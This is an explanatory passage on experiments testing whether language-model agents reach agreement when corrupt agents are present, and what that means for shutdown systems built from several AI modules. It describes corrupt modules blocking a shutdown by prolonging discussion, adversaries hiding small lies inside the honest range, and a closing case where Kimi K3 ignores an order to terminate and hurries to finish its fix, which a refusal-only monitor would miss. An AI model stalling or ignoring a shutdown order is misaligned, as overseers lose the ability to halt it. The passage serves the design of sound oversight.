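Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can reach agreement by exchanging messages. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents sent everyone a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to finish. A run ended when two-thirds of all the agents voted to finish, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had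 no reason to prefer any particular number.

This is trivial for ordinary programs when all of them are honest, since they can exchange their numbers once and all adopt the lowest. The language models often failed:

| Runs with no corrupt agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-14B) | 67.4% |
| Larger model, warned that corrupt agents might be present | 59.1% |
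| Larger model, no such warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The warning made the agents less likely to agree, even though all of them were honest. A company that tells its modules to distrust one another may therefore make them less reliable when nothing is wrong.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four corrupt agents to eight honest ones, all using the larger model. A single corrupt agent made agreement collapse. Most failed runs ran out of time, and the corrupt agents rarely got the group to settle on a wrong result.

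With one, two or three corrupt agents, *n* was more than 3*f*. With four, *n* was exactly 3*f*, but the corrupt agents in this experiment had to send the same message to everyone, and agreement then needs only *n* > 2*f*. Ordinary programs could therefore have agreed in every group. With one corrupt process among nine, they would need two rounds.

The experiment defines success more strictly than the theorem does, because the final number must be one that an honest agent started with. No protocol can guarantee this when nine agents all propose different numbers, since the corrupt agent's number may win. The stricter definition explains few of the failures, however, because the groups seldom finished with an invalid result.

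The voting rule may explain some of the delays. If the corrupt agents never vote to finish, the group needs votes from six of the eight honest agents when there is one corrupt agent, and from seven when there are two. When there are three or four, all eight honest agents have to vote to finish in the same round.

Running out of time is a serious failure for a shutdown system. If several AI modules must agree before the system halts an agent, one corrupt module can prevent the shutdown by prolonging the discussion, unless the system halts the agent by default when the modules miss a deadline.

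### Filtering the messages

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. That many honest agents keeps *n* above 3*f* for up to seven corrupt ones, but agreement often failed well below that limit. With six corrupt agents, all runs failed, whether they lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

They then added a simple filter, borrowed from a 1980s algorithm for approximate agreement. Before each agent sees the numbers from the last round, a program removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, as a trimmed mean does. The language model chooses its next number from what remains. The table shows how often all honest agents ended with the same number, in sets of ten runs. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

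| Temperature | Corrupt agents | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Designers do not need to know the exact number of corrupt agents. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove the six highest and six lowest numbers, it worked every time with zero, two or four corrupt agents. When all the agents were honest, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%. The remaining numbers were close together, which made it easier for the models to settle on one.

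The filter also kept working when there were too many corrupt agents for any guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some attack would succeed. The corrupt agents in this experiment were told to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers automatically, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer adversary could choose numbers inside the honest range. Small, coordinated lies do the most damage to trimmed averages in distributed learning because they also stay inside that range.

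### Why the theorem does not cover these models

The agreement theorem states that when *n* > 3*f*, some procedure leads to agreement if at least *n* − *f* processes follow it. It does not guarantee that every group with enough honest members will agree. Anand and Pappas stress this point, and attribute the failures to the difference between what a prompted model does and what a suitable procedure could achieve.

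In these experiments, "honest" meant that a model had instructions to help the group agree, whereas an honest process in the theorem follows the protocol exactly. A process that departs from the protocol counts towards *f*, whether the cause is malice, confusion or a misread message. Fifteen models with instructions to help the group agree can therefore all count as faulty if they depart from the protocol, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

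Both experiments used small models, and current frontier models would probably do much better. A stronger model might also follow a written protocol reliably if its instructions included one. But the theorem requires correct behaviour in every case, so a 99% success rate per step is not enough. If seven models must each complete three steps, all 21 steps succeed only 81% of the time at that rate, assuming independent errors.

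A safer design leaves the protocol to ordinary programs and asks each language model only whether to halt the agent. The programs can then meet the theorem's conditions, and they will agree on what each model reported. A mistaken model acts like a faulty sensor, and a majority vote can correct its error unless most of the models make the same mistake, as the evaluators did in mathematics.

The device that carries out the order should also be an ordinary program. In one test, Biyani and colleagues sent Kimi K3 a message that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and must terminate immediately. The model treated the order as a reason to hurry, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In most of the noncompliant responses on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay. A monitor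 that checked only for refusals would have missed these responses.
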